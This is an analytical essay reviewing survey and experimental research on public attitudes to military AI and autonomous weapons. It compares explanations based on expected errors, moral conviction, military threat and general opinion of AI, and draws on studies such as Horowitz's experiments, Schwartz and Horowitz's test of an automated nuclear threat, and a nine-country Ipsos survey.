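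In the equation for uses by organisations, the 94% of people who called the nuclear case risky lower its predicted rating by about 1.5 points. The 62% who called it unnatural lower it by about 1.6 points, and the 64% who saw reduced accountability lower it by 0.6. By this estimate, the feeling that a machine has no place in such a decision lowers the rating about as much as the perceived danger does.

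The figure of 91.4% describes averages, which hide disagreement, so it does not show how well the researchers could predict one person's views. The participants also ticked the qualities shortly before rating the same uses, so some may have ticked "unnatural" because they disliked the idea. To allow for this, the researchers averaged the perceptions of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it, and the qualities then explained 46.6%. That is still a lot, but the estimate of 1.6 points for unnaturalness is probably too high. "Unnatural" is also a vaguer complaint than principled opposition, since participants chose it most often for a romance with a robot.

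### Telling conviction from a belief about errors

People who say it is wrong to let a machine kill may mean that it would be wrong even if the machine never erred, or that it is wrong to risk lives on software that makes mistakes. They may not know which they mean until someone offers them a reliable machine, so changing the facts is a stronger test than asking for their reasons. In Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's drone experiment, a third of participants still chose the human pilot when the autonomous drone was much less likely to hit civilians by mistake. The size of the drone's advantage made little difference, as one would expect if most of those who chose the human pilot did not care about accuracy.

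That third is only a rough estimate of the number of principled opponents, since some people may have doubted the figures and others may have picked the safer drone as the lesser evil. Concern for dignity no longer reliably predicted people's choices once the autonomous drone was the safer one, which counts against the view.

There is also some evidence that people hold machines and humans to the same standards. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) summarises research in which ordinary people applied the same norms to artificial agents and humans making life-and-death decisions. A machine that obeyed those norms should satisfy people who want nothing more, but someone can think that a robot should spare a wounded soldier and also that nobody should have sent a robot.

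The most direct test so far is a trial described in Alex Chan and Melisa Kurtis's *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They planned to survey 1,500 American adults in May 2026, randomly assigning each to one of four cases. The AI is either an autonomous weapon or a judge, and it either acts alone or works under a human who authorises or can override each decision. Participants first choose between the AI and the existing human system when both perform equally well. The researchers then improve the AI by 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and for those who still refuse, in steps up to 100%. They do this separately for performance, cost, and a measure of fairness or protection, which for weapons is civilian protection. They call a person who refuses every offer a "never-switcher".

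Participants can say they oppose an AI without giving anything up, so the trial also includes a decision about money. The researchers set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against the type of AI being studied, which for weapons is Stop Killer Robots. Participants can cancel, halve, keep, raise or double the donation, and any change reduces the bonus they would receive if the researchers drew their name. Chan and Kurtis do not appear to have published results yet.

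The view that opposition rests on moral conviction would be hard to defend if the trial found few never-switchers among people who considered a weapon acting alone. Finding many would support the view, but only if there were far fewer when a human authorised each strike. If people refused both versions equally often, they would be objecting to AI in war altogether, or distrusting the army that used it. If as many people refused a better AI judge as refused a better weapon, they would be objecting to machines passing judgment on human beings, and killing would be only one case of that. Some of that reluctance may come from a belief that machines have no mind, which a later section examines.

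Even people who refuse every offer might be thinking of outcomes the offers left out, such as an enemy hacking the weapon or a small clash growing into a war. Chan and Kurtis ask about both fears, and about accountability and dignity, in separate questions, so they can check whether people refuse every offer mainly because they expect disaster. Their study lacks a further test, in which researchers would ask opponents for their reasons, give a random half of them credible evidence that the weapon spares civilians, and then ask everyone again about a ban. If opponents who had said that machines must never kill changed their minds as often as those who had complained of technical failures, that would suggest the moral objections expressed a concern about errors.

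## Third view: support follows threat and military power

On the third view, most people judge an autonomous weapon as they would a tank or a missile, by asking whether it works, whether it keeps their own soldiers alive and whether the enemy has one. They can answer these questions without any idea of how AI reasons or fails, so this view leaves little room for folk models. The first two views assume that autonomous weapons trouble people because a machine does the choosing, but on this view most people hardly think about that.

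This view predicts the shift in Gallup's survey, where more Americans favoured than opposed developing the weapons once other nations had them first. Research on nuclear weapons also supports it. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino told participants in an American experiment that a nuclear strike on a Syrian laboratory was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. As a reader pointed out on Duck of Minerva, 39% preferred the nuclear strike and 52% would have approved of it. If so many people will accept even nuclear weapons because they work better, reluctance about autonomous weapons should give way at least as easily. However, Allison and colleagues later found much stronger resistance to nuclear strikes, so the result depends a good deal on the scenario.

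### Horowitz's experiment

Michael Horowitz published the best-known test of this view for autonomous weapons in Research & Politics in 2016. He asked Americans a question close to the one Charli Carpenter had asked in 2013. One group answered it with no further information, while the others first read some military context. Some read that the weapons would protect American troops from attack. Some read that autonomous weapons were more effective than other weapons, and others read that they were not.

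Among participants given no context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was significantly higher among people who read that the weapons were more useful or would protect troops, and Horowitz concluded that public opposition is "contextual". He used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country, but their answers to the question without context resembled those in Carpenter's national survey.

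Horowitz also said that moral qualms go away once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the Colgate Maroon-News student newspaper's report of a talk. That overstates what Gallup's later survey found, since about a third of Americans remained opposed.

*How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013), a survey of 1,000 Americans, found that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military opposed the weapons more strongly than the general public did. Active-duty troops opposed them most. If people supported autonomous weapons mainly to keep troops out of danger, troops should be among the strongest supporters, so the result suggests that those closest to the danger don't find this reason compelling. However, the sample can't have included many active-duty troops,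 so the ranking is uncertain, and soldiers may also be defending their profession.

### Can a leading question measure conscience?

Horowitz concluded from his experiment that because a little context could shift opinion, it was too early for campaigners to claim that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience, the legal standard in the Martens Clause. Carpenter rejected this in Duck of Minerva, arguing in part that Horowitz had tested only circumstances that favour the weapons. Carpenter cited research by Sarah Kreps, who argued that pollsters had inflated support for American drone strikes by writing questions that assumed the strikes were legal and effective. Support fell when Kreps removed the assumption, and fell further when the question mentioned civilian casualties.

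Carpenter also argued that Horowitz was not measuring conscience. Under the laws of war, commanders weigh military necessity against humanitarian concerns, but his questions covered only the military side. Similarly, a person who would accept torture in an emergency may still think it is wrong. More people say they accept torture when a pollster describes a ticking bomb and assures them that torture works, yet Carpenter cites research by Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and others that found a majority of Americans opposed it throughout George W. Bush's presidency.

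In the 2013 survey, Carpenter asked people a plain question about autonomous weapons and then asked them to explain their answers. The vast majority of supporters wanted to protect their own country's forces, and few were thinking of civilians. Opponents tended to give moral reasons, along with some fears of disaster. These answers suggest that the third view describes supporters better than opponents. Supporters may be judging military advantage, while opponents may be judging right and wrong.

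In reply, Horowitz argued that nearly every survey question frames the issue somehow, including Carpenter's. Most people know little about foreign policy and pay it little attention, so their answers may be what the political scientist John Zaller called non-attitudes, opinions that people produce only because someone has asked. Asking for reasons doesn't solve this problem, because moral attitudes are often unconscious, and people who struggle to put them into words may give different reasons on different occasions. In a real debate, politicians and campaigners would supply the context, and an experiment can show in advance how their arguments might affect opinion. Horowitz also denied having claimed to measure the public conscience, and doubted that the Martens Clause excludes people who reach their view by weighing costs and benefits.

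There is now more evidence than in 2016 on whether opinion without context is unstable. Opposition in the Ipsos polls barely changed between 2018 and the end of 2020, when it was 62%, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). Gallup's 2025 figures are almost the same as those Horowitz got from his plain question nine years earlier, although the samples and wording differed.

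Totals can hold steady even if individual opinions don't, because more or less random answers cancel out in a large sample. To check, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question twice and count how many changed sides. In later work with Sarah Maxey, Horowitz ties the stability of an attitude to moral conviction and accepts that some of the opposition is firm.

Carpenter is more convincing about people's moral views, because someone who agrees to an exception under pressure may still think autonomous weapons are wrong. But Horowitz has the stronger argument about public demand for policy, because by the time a government decides on these weapons, the public will have heard about enemies, soldiers' lives or effectiveness.

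It's less clear how many people the context persuaded. Carpenter notes that 50% of Horowitz's participants still opposed the weapons after reading that they were necessary and effective, compared with 48% who opposed them without any context. If the two figures are comparable, any new support came mostly from people who had been undecided, and support could have risen by at most 12 points, from 38% to 50%. But Carpenter may have been referring to only one of the groups, and opinion in the others may have shifted more.

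### Rivals, allies and treaties

Most of Horowitz's participants can't have had much experience with AI. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) tested the threat explanation again with 2,500 Americans, reasoning that people now know AI better and the world has become more uncertain. They examined correlations between attitudes and ran an experiment.

In the survey, people were more likely to support lethal AI weapons if they supported AI in general, approved of militarism and American hegemony, or thought that other countries were competing with the United States. Apart from general support for AI, these are opinions about power, which fits the third view. But someone who already likes the weapons may point to foreign competition to justify them, so the correlation can't show that perceived competition came first.

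The experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told some participants that rivals were already developing such weapons and told others that allies were. Support rose in both groups. The third view predicts the result for rivals, but the result for allies is harder to attribute to fear, since an ally's weapon doesn't endanger Americans. People may want their country to keep up with other countries, including allies. They may also take an ally's programme as a sign that respectable governments find the weapons acceptable, or conclude that the weapons are coming whatever the United States does. Gallup's question about "other nations" has the same ambiguity.

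These motives have different implications for policy. A treaty with reliable inspections should reassure someone who fears a rival's weapons. It would appeal less to someone who wants the United States to be ahead of every other country. Someone who follows the lead of U.S. allies would presumably support the treaty if those allies joined it.

DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that news of foreign weapons made people more willing for their country to build its own, but it did not change their support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can hold both positions, just as a homeowner may buy a gun because the neighbours have them and still vote for gun control. The Gallup result therefore does not prove that voters will give up on a treaty once China moves first.

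The finding is limited because cooperation is easy to favour when it requires no sacrifice. A harder test would be to ask people whether the United States should keep to a treaty while a rival was breaking it.

### The machine that won't back down

In most of this research, the threat is that an enemy will have better weapons. An enemy could also frighten people by letting a machine make a decision, and people's beliefs about machines would then matter a great deal. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) studied this possibility with nuclear weapons.

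A nuclear threat is hard to believe when the other side can strike back, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Strategists compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has an advantage, because the other driver now knows that only he can swerve. An automated launch system could work in the same way. A leader might lose his nerve, but the prospect of suicide would not stop a computer from launching unless somebody had programmed it to take that into account.

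The Soviet Union built something close to this during the Cold War, a system known as Dead Hand. Once officers had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to watch for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. The officer made the final decision, so the system was only partly automated.

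Schwartz and Horowitz asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of NATO attacking its forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect the attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that this system is on.

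The researchers registered their predictions in advance and ran the experiment three times. They surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023 and about 1,060 more in February 2024. For the second group, they removed a sentence saying that a computer, and not Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of Parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the threat that Putin controlled.

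| Question | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is Russia to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks? | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| Should Britain join the attack anyway? | Less support; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Slightly less support, not significant | Support about 9 points lower |
| How likely is Russia to launch by mistake? | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

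Members of the public therefore found the automated threat more believable, but it made them significantly less willing to fight in only the first sample. MPs thought a launch equally likely in both cases, but were more inclined to back down when a machine was in charge. A nine-point difference is only about ten of the 117 MPs, so a few changed answers could have altered the result considerably.

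Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimate of the chance that the machine would launch, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. This explanation works only if MPs dislike not knowing the odds, apart from how high the odds are. An MP who simply multiplied the chance of a launch by the damage it would do would treat two threats with the same chance alike. They also suggest that MPs may find it easier to justify a retreat to voters when the threat is unprecedented.

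The public's answers combine the belief that a machine will carry out any order, however terrible, with the seemingly conflicting belief that it may malfunction and do what nobody ordered. Both beliefs make an automated arsenal more frightening, and the experiment can't fully separate them. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and someone who expected the system to malfunction in the confusion of war would also give a high estimate. Part of the 12-point rise may therefore come from fear of a malfunction rather than from belief that the machine would carry out the threat. The MPs did not think the machine more likely either to launch by mistake or to carry out the threat.

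An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), reported that belief in the threat accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on the first sample's willingness to fight. Fear of accidents is an obvious candidate to explain the rest.

All of these results concern an enemy's machine, and nobody asked whether Britain should automate its own arsenal. The questions closest to public demand were about military spending and nuclear disarmament, and only the public samples were asked them. People were more willing to spend on defence and less willing to disarm after an explicit nuclear threat than after a vague warning from Putin. In the first sample, whether Putin or a computer controlled the launch made no significant difference to either answer, though support for disarmament was already so low after any nuclear threat that it had little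 room to fall. The answers still fit the third view well, because Russia's nuclear threat made people want stronger defences and AI had no measurable further effect.

The experiments are more worrying for what they imply about governments. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have made some commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. If a threat is more effective when a machine would carry it out regardless of the consequences, a reckless leader has a reason to build such a system or pretend to have one. Participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was real. In an actual crisis, nobody could be so sure, so the advantage would probably be smaller.

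### Does it matter who the enemy is?

In the four-country experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, the enemy's identity made no significant difference to people's answers. This is a problem for a simple version of the third view, in which fear of a powerful enemy makes people accept any weapon that might stop it, because their answers should then depend on who the enemy is.

A narrower version of this view still holds. Support seems to depend more on what weapons other armies have than on whom one's own army is fighting. Rosendorf and colleagues varied the enemy, whereas Gallup and DiGiuseppe and colleagues asked people to consider that other countries had the weapons or were developing them. Support changed when participants learned that their own side might fall behind, and news about allies was enough to change it. The four-country experiment can't show what happens when people feel safe,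 because both of its opponents, a terrorist group and an aggressive state, were dangerous.

Differences between countries only partly fit the third view. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* shows that in 2018 Israel had the second-highest support after India, at 41%. Both countries have long-standing conflicts with their neighbours. But South Koreans live within range of North Korean artillery, and 74% of them opposed the weapons, according to Amnesty International USA. Poland, which borders Russian territory, was close to the average, with 22% in favour and 62% against, although the survey predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

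A more recent survey, by Jungherr and colleagues in January 2026, covered all six kinds of military AI described earlier and measured how far people trusted particular powers to behave responsibly. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of military AI. The link was weak. Going from complete trust in Russia to none corresponds to about 0.3 points more support on a seven-point scale. In France and Britain there was no clear link. Distrust of China had no clear link to support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan, where a threat from China is most obvious.

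Jungherr and colleagues also found that people with more confidence in international rules and institutions to keep the peace were somewhat more supportive of military AI, although the researchers had expected the opposite. These people may trust institutions in general, including their own armed forces, and so worry less about what the army would do with AI.

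## Fourth view: people judge military AI as they judge AI in general

People who have confidence in international institutions also tend to approve of military AI, which seems odd. One explanation is that a favourable opinion formed in one area spreads to others, and the fourth view applies this idea to AI itself. Most people know AI from chatbots, film recommendations, and arguments about what it will do to jobs and elections. On this view, when a pollster asks about AI in war, people fall back on the opinion they already have. Someone who thinks AI makes hospitals and offices work better expects it to make armies work better too.

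If this view is right, people who expect more good from AI in civilian life should be more supportive of military AI than others who are just as hawkish and just as opposed to machines that kill. The view doesn't require anyone to believe that a chatbot and an air defence system are alike.

### Nine countries, six military uses

Jungherr and colleagues tested this prediction against two of the rival explanations in one survey, with hypotheses registered in advance. Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adult internet users in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The table gives the average ratings in four countries, including the least supportive overall (the UK) and the most supportive (China).

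| Use of AI | UK | Germany | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes in combat | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
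| Detects and destroys enemy units with no human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

The paper gives the midpoint of its 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. Of the 54 averages (six uses in nine countries), all but the British rating of the autonomous system are on the favourable side of 4. In every country, people rated the three non-lethal uses higher than the three lethal ones, and rated the autonomous system lowest.

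These averages probably overstate acceptance, because they include only the ratings people gave. The share of "cannot assess" answers ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and 1,097 of the 9,000 respondents rated none of the six uses. Those 1,097 tended to see fewer benefits in AI and to object more strongly to autonomous weapons on principle. The analysis of what explained support used statistical estimates for missing answers, and its results were almost the same without the 1,097.

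### Measuring the rival explanations

To measure the attitudes that might explain these ratings, the researchers asked people how much they agreed with sets of statements, again on a scale from 1 to 7, and averaged the answers in each set.

- AI benefits: AI will bring strong economic growth, help governments plan and manage crises, help parties communicate with voters, and help humanity deal with existential threats.
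- AI risks: AI will destroy many jobs, cost people control over their lives, help parties manipulate voters, and threaten humanity if nobody checks its development.
- Principled opposition: machines must never decide over life and death without human control, autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms, and using lethal ones is morally unacceptable.
- Hawkishness: war is sometimes necessary, the country needs a strong military to achieve anything abroad, and it should do everything, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. Agreeing that force is never justified lowered the score.

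They then ran a regression that included these attitudes along with age, gender, education, confidence in the international order and trust in major powers. For each attitude, the coefficient b is the difference in support, on the 1–7 scale, that goes with one more point on that attitude.

Perceived benefits had by far the largest coefficient (b = 0.45), followed by hawkishness (b = 0.17). Perceived risks had a coefficient of 0.10, which means that, unexpectedly, more worried people were slightly more supportive. The coefficient for principled opposition was indistinguishable from zero (b = −0.01). If two people are alike except that one scores 3 on AI benefits and the other scores 6, the one who scores 6 should rate the six uses about 1.35 points higher on average. A three-point gap in hawkishness goes with a difference of about half a point, and a three-point gap in principled opposition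 goes with almost no difference.

This result favours the fourth view and fits the link that *AI on the Battlefield?* found between general support for AI and support for lethal AI weapons. *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (Jungherr, 2026), a presentation of the same nine-country survey, found that perceived benefits also strongly predict approval of police uses such as live facial recognition and crime prediction. Fear of crime and trust in the police have separate effects on approval of these uses, as hawkishness does for military AI.

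The fourth view may also help explain why support was highest in China in the four-country experiment, since expected errors did not explain this. In the nine-country survey, China had the highest average score for AI benefits (5.24), followed by Taiwan (5.00), and these two were also the most supportive of military AI. Only about 5% of the variation in support is between countries, and the measured attitudes and demographics account for roughly half of that. Britain doesn't fit the pattern. Its public sees more benefit in AI than the German, French or Finnish public but is the least supportive of military uses.

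### The autonomous system on its own

Averaging six uses could hide an objection that applies to only one of them. Someone who thinks machines must never kill has no reason to reject software that reads satellite images. Jungherr and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for the autonomous system alone, a step they had not preregistered. They standardised the attitudes to make them comparable. Each figure below is the difference in rating, in points on the 1–7 scale, that goes with a typical difference in that attitude (one standard deviation, or about 1.4 points for benefits).

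| Attitude | All six uses | Three non-lethal uses | Three lethal uses | Autonomous system only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI benefits | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| AI risks | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Hawkishness | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Principled opposition | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.08 | −0.17 |

Principled opposition has no effect on average support across the six uses because its effects on lethal and non-lethal uses cancel out. People who hold it strongly are very slightly more favourable than others to the non-lethal uses and less favourable to the lethal ones, and the gap is widest for the system that kills without human approval. Moral conviction therefore seems to concern a particular kind of weapon rather than military AI as a whole. Campaigners who use the image of a killer robot to turn people against targeting software would be relying on a connection that most of the public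 doesn't make.

For the autonomous system, perceived benefits still matter about four times as much as principled opposition. Hawkishness matters only about half as much as it does for the six uses together, which is some evidence against the third view. People who favour military strength support military AI more than others do, but much of that extra support disappears when the system acts alone.

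These figures explain why some people rate the system higher than others, but not why ratings are low overall. Nearly everyone is concerned about human control. Average agreement that machines must never decide over life and death without human control was 6.05 out of 7 in the United States and 5.49 in China, where it was lowest. A concern this widely shared can lower ratings across the whole public while explaining little of the difference between people. Ratings fell when the description removed the human. In the United States, the average dropped by half a point between AI that suggests attacks and AI that destroys the enemy by itself. The survey can't show how much of that drop comes from moral conviction and how much from expecting more mistakes.

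The American answers also look contradictory, because people who agreed so strongly that machines must never decide over life and death still gave the autonomous system 4.31, slightly better than neutral. This is probably partly because the item describes a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which could mean incoming drones or empty vehicles, and never mentions a death. Jungherr and colleagues accept that an offensive weapon would probably have produced a stronger link with principled opposition. Another possible reason is that it is easy to agree with a principle in the abstract.

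### Why would people who fear AI be more supportive?

Among people who see the same benefits in AI, those who see more risk were slightly more supportive of its military uses in all the analyses, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. This doesn't mean that the people most afraid of AI are the strongest supporters of its military use. Based on the survey's figures, a pessimist who scores 2 on benefits and 6 on risks should rate the six uses about 1.4 points lower than an optimist who scores 6 on benefits and 2 on risks.

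The result also need not contradict the study of a hundred uses of AI, where uses that more people called risky were less acceptable. Participants in that study judged the danger of each use, whereas Jungherr and colleagues asked about the dangers of AI to society. Someone can worry about mass unemployment without thinking that evacuation software is dangerous.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest several explanations, including the logic of an arms race. If AI is powerful enough to be dangerous and other countries are developing it, people may conclude that their own army needs it too. This is plausible, since news of foreign weapons programmes raised support in the *AI on the Battlefield?* experiment. However, three of the four risk statements are about jobs, control over one's life and voters, which have little to do with foreign armies. People with more confidence in the international order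 were also more supportive, the opposite of what we would expect from arms-race logic.

Another explanation is that the risk questions partly measure how important people think AI is. Someone who expects AI to change everything will agree both that it could destroy jobs and that it could help win wars, while someone who thinks it is mostly hype will agree with neither. Knowledge of AI could have the same effect if people who know more about it see more of its dangers and uses. The survey didn't measure knowledge, so the researchers couldn't check this.

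Another explanation, which they don't discuss, is that some people tend to agree with survey statements and choose high numbers whatever the question. This habit alone would make perceived benefits, perceived risks, confidence in the international order and ratings of military AI rise together. There are signs of it in Taiwan, where average agreement was 5.48 with the statement that military force is never justified and 5.31 with the statement that Taiwan should do everything, including using force, to prevent attacks. Some respondents may have made an exception for self-defence, but others were probably just agreeing. Ipsos removed 1,388 people who answered far too quickly or gave the same answer down the page, but this wouldn't remove people who read the questions and still tend to agree.

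If this habit is common, the true link between perceived benefits and support is weaker than 0.45. Principled opposition also matters more than it appears to in the survey, because the habit would make its negative effect look smaller. The habit probably doesn't explain the whole result, since respondents rated statements about benefits and risks on the same scale, yet benefits matter more than four times as much.

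### What counts as everyday AI

Jungherr and colleagues conclude that experience with smart toasters may matter more than fear of killer robots. Their data don't support this, because the analysis included no questions about what AI people use or how well it works for them. The benefits questions are about economic growth, government planning, political parties and existential threats. Two of the four are close to being about whether AI makes the state more capable, so it isn't surprising that people who agree also approve when the state uses AI in war. Trust in government, which the analysis doesn't include, could explain part of both answers.

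The questions also measure whether people expect good from AI, rather than their folk model of it, meaning what they think it is and how they think it fails. Someone may expect economic growth from AI because they think it is an obedient tool, is smarter than any minister, or never makes mistakes, and would get the same score in each case. The fourth view could therefore be right that goodwill toward AI carries over to military AI, even if folk models have little effect on which military uses people accept.

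The survey also can't show which attitude came first. News of AI drones defending Ukraine could persuade someone that AI helps humanity against existential threats, in which case their opinion of military AI would shape their opinion of AI in general. Jungherr nevertheless concludes in the presentation that shaping support for military AI means shaping how people see AI's role in everyday life. To test that, researchers would have to try to change the opinion of civilian AI in a randomly chosen group and see whether the group's opinion of military AI also changed.

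The comparison between explanations was also incomplete. The researchers didn't ask how often people expected an autonomous weapon to hit the wrong target, so they couldn't test the first view, for which Peace Research Center Prague reports evidence from three of the nine countries. They measured principled opposition but not outcome-based opposition. If people who expect good things from AI also expect it to make fewer mistakes, some of the 0.74 for the autonomous system may be due to expected errors. The sample leaves out Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India and South Korea, where people may think about military AI more often and in more detail.

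### Familiarity and approval

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023), an earlier American study, came closer to measuring experience and got a different result for weapons. It analysed surveys of 1,000 adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, in which respondents rated their support for four autonomous technologies from 1 to 4. In 2020 the researchers also scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5. People earned points for using AI at home or at work, for saying they used algorithms when a service suggested films or music, and for answering two questions about what counts as AI and machine learning. The average score was only 1.26.

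| Technology | Average support in 2020 (1–4) | Change for each point of familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 2.41 | +0.09 |
| Autonomous surgery | 2.37 | +0.10 |
| Autonomous cyber defence | 2.36 | +0.06 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.03 | −0.01 (no clear effect) |

People more familiar with AI were more supportive of military cyber defence and every civilian use, but not of autonomous weapons. Horowitz and colleagues had expected this. They reasoned that ordinary people may one day ride in a driverless car or have surgery performed by a robot, but will never operate an autonomous weapon, and what they know of such weapons comes from films and campaigns. Getting used to AI in daily life therefore gives them little reason to feel easier about these weapons.

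In the study's appendix, people who answered the knowledge questions correctly were significantly less supportive of autonomous weapons, but the main text reports that knowledge made no significant difference to support for any of the four technologies. The main text and appendix also give conflicting results on whether people who used AI at home or work were significantly more supportive of the weapons. The researchers suspect the knowledge questions were too hard, so this is weak evidence that informed people are more wary.

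One result does fit a broad version of the fourth view. People who had used ride-hailing apps more often before the pandemic were more supportive of driverless cars. The researchers had predicted this because these people were already used to letting someone else drive. The same people were also significantly more supportive of autonomous weapons, even after the analysis controlled for age, gender, education, party and whether they lived in a city. Using ride-hailing apps teaches people nothing about weapons, so a general willingness to hand over control, or to try new technology, could explain both results better than experience of AI does.

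*COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies*, by the same four researchers, reports that the share of Americans somewhat or very supportive of the weapons also fell, from 40.7% in 2018 to 31% in 2020. The share supportive of cyber defence fell from 57.6% to 47.3%. Support for autonomous surgery slipped too, and support for driverless cars hardly changed. Opinion may have moved the other way in Japan, where a 2024 online survey cited by Biały and colleagues found growing acceptance of autonomous military technology.

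Since then, *AI on the Battlefield?* and the nine-country survey have both found that general opinions of AI do carry over to weapons. These findings are compatible with the older study's, because people can be familiar with a technology without thinking well of it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day at work may be convinced that they will lose their job to it. Similarly, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". If approval of AI carries over to weapons but familiarity doesn't, the spread of AI into offices and homes won't by itself make the public more willing to see it in weapons. The wording of the questions may also matter, since Horowitz and colleagues asked about autonomous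 weapons and Jungherr and colleagues about a defence system.

American opinion of AI has also become more anxious since Ipsos finished its interviews in early March 2026. In September, Quinnipiac University reported that more people expected AI to do harm than good in their day-to-day lives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that Americans are increasingly worried but still hopeful, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. On the fourth view, future support for military AI depends on whether people stop expecting benefits from AI, since greater worry alone did not go with less support in the nine-country survey. Asking the same six questions again in the same countries would help to test this, because people whose views on weapons come from hawkishness or moral conviction about killing would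 have no reason to change them when they expect less from AI in general.

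## Does seeing AI as a mind change what people want?

The nine-country survey measured whether people expect good from AI, but not whether they think it has a mind. That belief could raise support for military AI if people object to machines deciding who dies because machines can't think or feel as humans do, or lower it if a mind is what makes AI frightening. The question matters more as people's views of AI change. Human-like metaphors for AI became more common in 2023 and 2024, and a short video about AI companions can make people see a chatbot as having more of a mind.

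Psychologists divide mind perception into "agency" (thinking and planning) and "experience" (feeling). According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022), people see adult humans as having a lot of both, and machines as having moderate agency and very little experience.

### Do people reject machines because they lack minds?

The idea that people are reluctant to let machines decide because they see machines as lacking a mind comes from *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018). In a series of online experiments, most with about 240 Americans and Canadians, half the participants read about a human making a life-changing decision and half read about a machine making it. Participants then rated whether the decision-maker was appropriate, should be the one to decide, and should be forbidden from deciding. The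 table gives the average ratings, from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable).

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Releasing prisoners on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

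In the military story, a US drone over Baghdad spots a man in a crowded suburb who matches the description of a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or a computer system called CompNet decides to fire a missile. The gap between the colonel and the computer is wide, but the gap for parole is wider, so the reluctance to let a computer decide isn't limited to killing.

The outcome of the strike didn't explain the gap either. In an experiment with 485 people, some read that the missile killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few bystanders. Success raised the ratings overall, but the colonel still averaged 3.53 across both outcomes, compared with 1.90 for CompNet. One successful strike is weak evidence of how often a system errs, though, so participants may still have expected CompNet to do worse next time.

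Participants also rated the decision-maker's mind. After the failed strike, they gave CompNet 2.63 out of 5 for agency and 1.16 for experience, and gave the colonel 3.62 and 3.28. Bigman and Gray then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups a third measurement accounts for. Perceived experience accounted for about 0.86 points of the 1.28-point gap in acceptability, and perceived agency for 0.20. The remainder was too small to distinguish from zero.

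The original story described the colonel as compassionate and CompNet as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which could have caused the result. So Bigman and Gray repeated the experiment without those descriptions. The gap hardly changed (2.77 versus 1.65), and perceived mind again accounted for most of it.

A more serious problem is that almost everyone gave the machine the lowest possible score for experience, so a decision-maker's score for the ability to feel mostly showed whether it was human. Any other difference between a colonel and a computer, such as that a colonel can be put on trial, would show up in the analysis as a difference in feeling. Participants also rated the decision-maker's mind after rating acceptability, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given.

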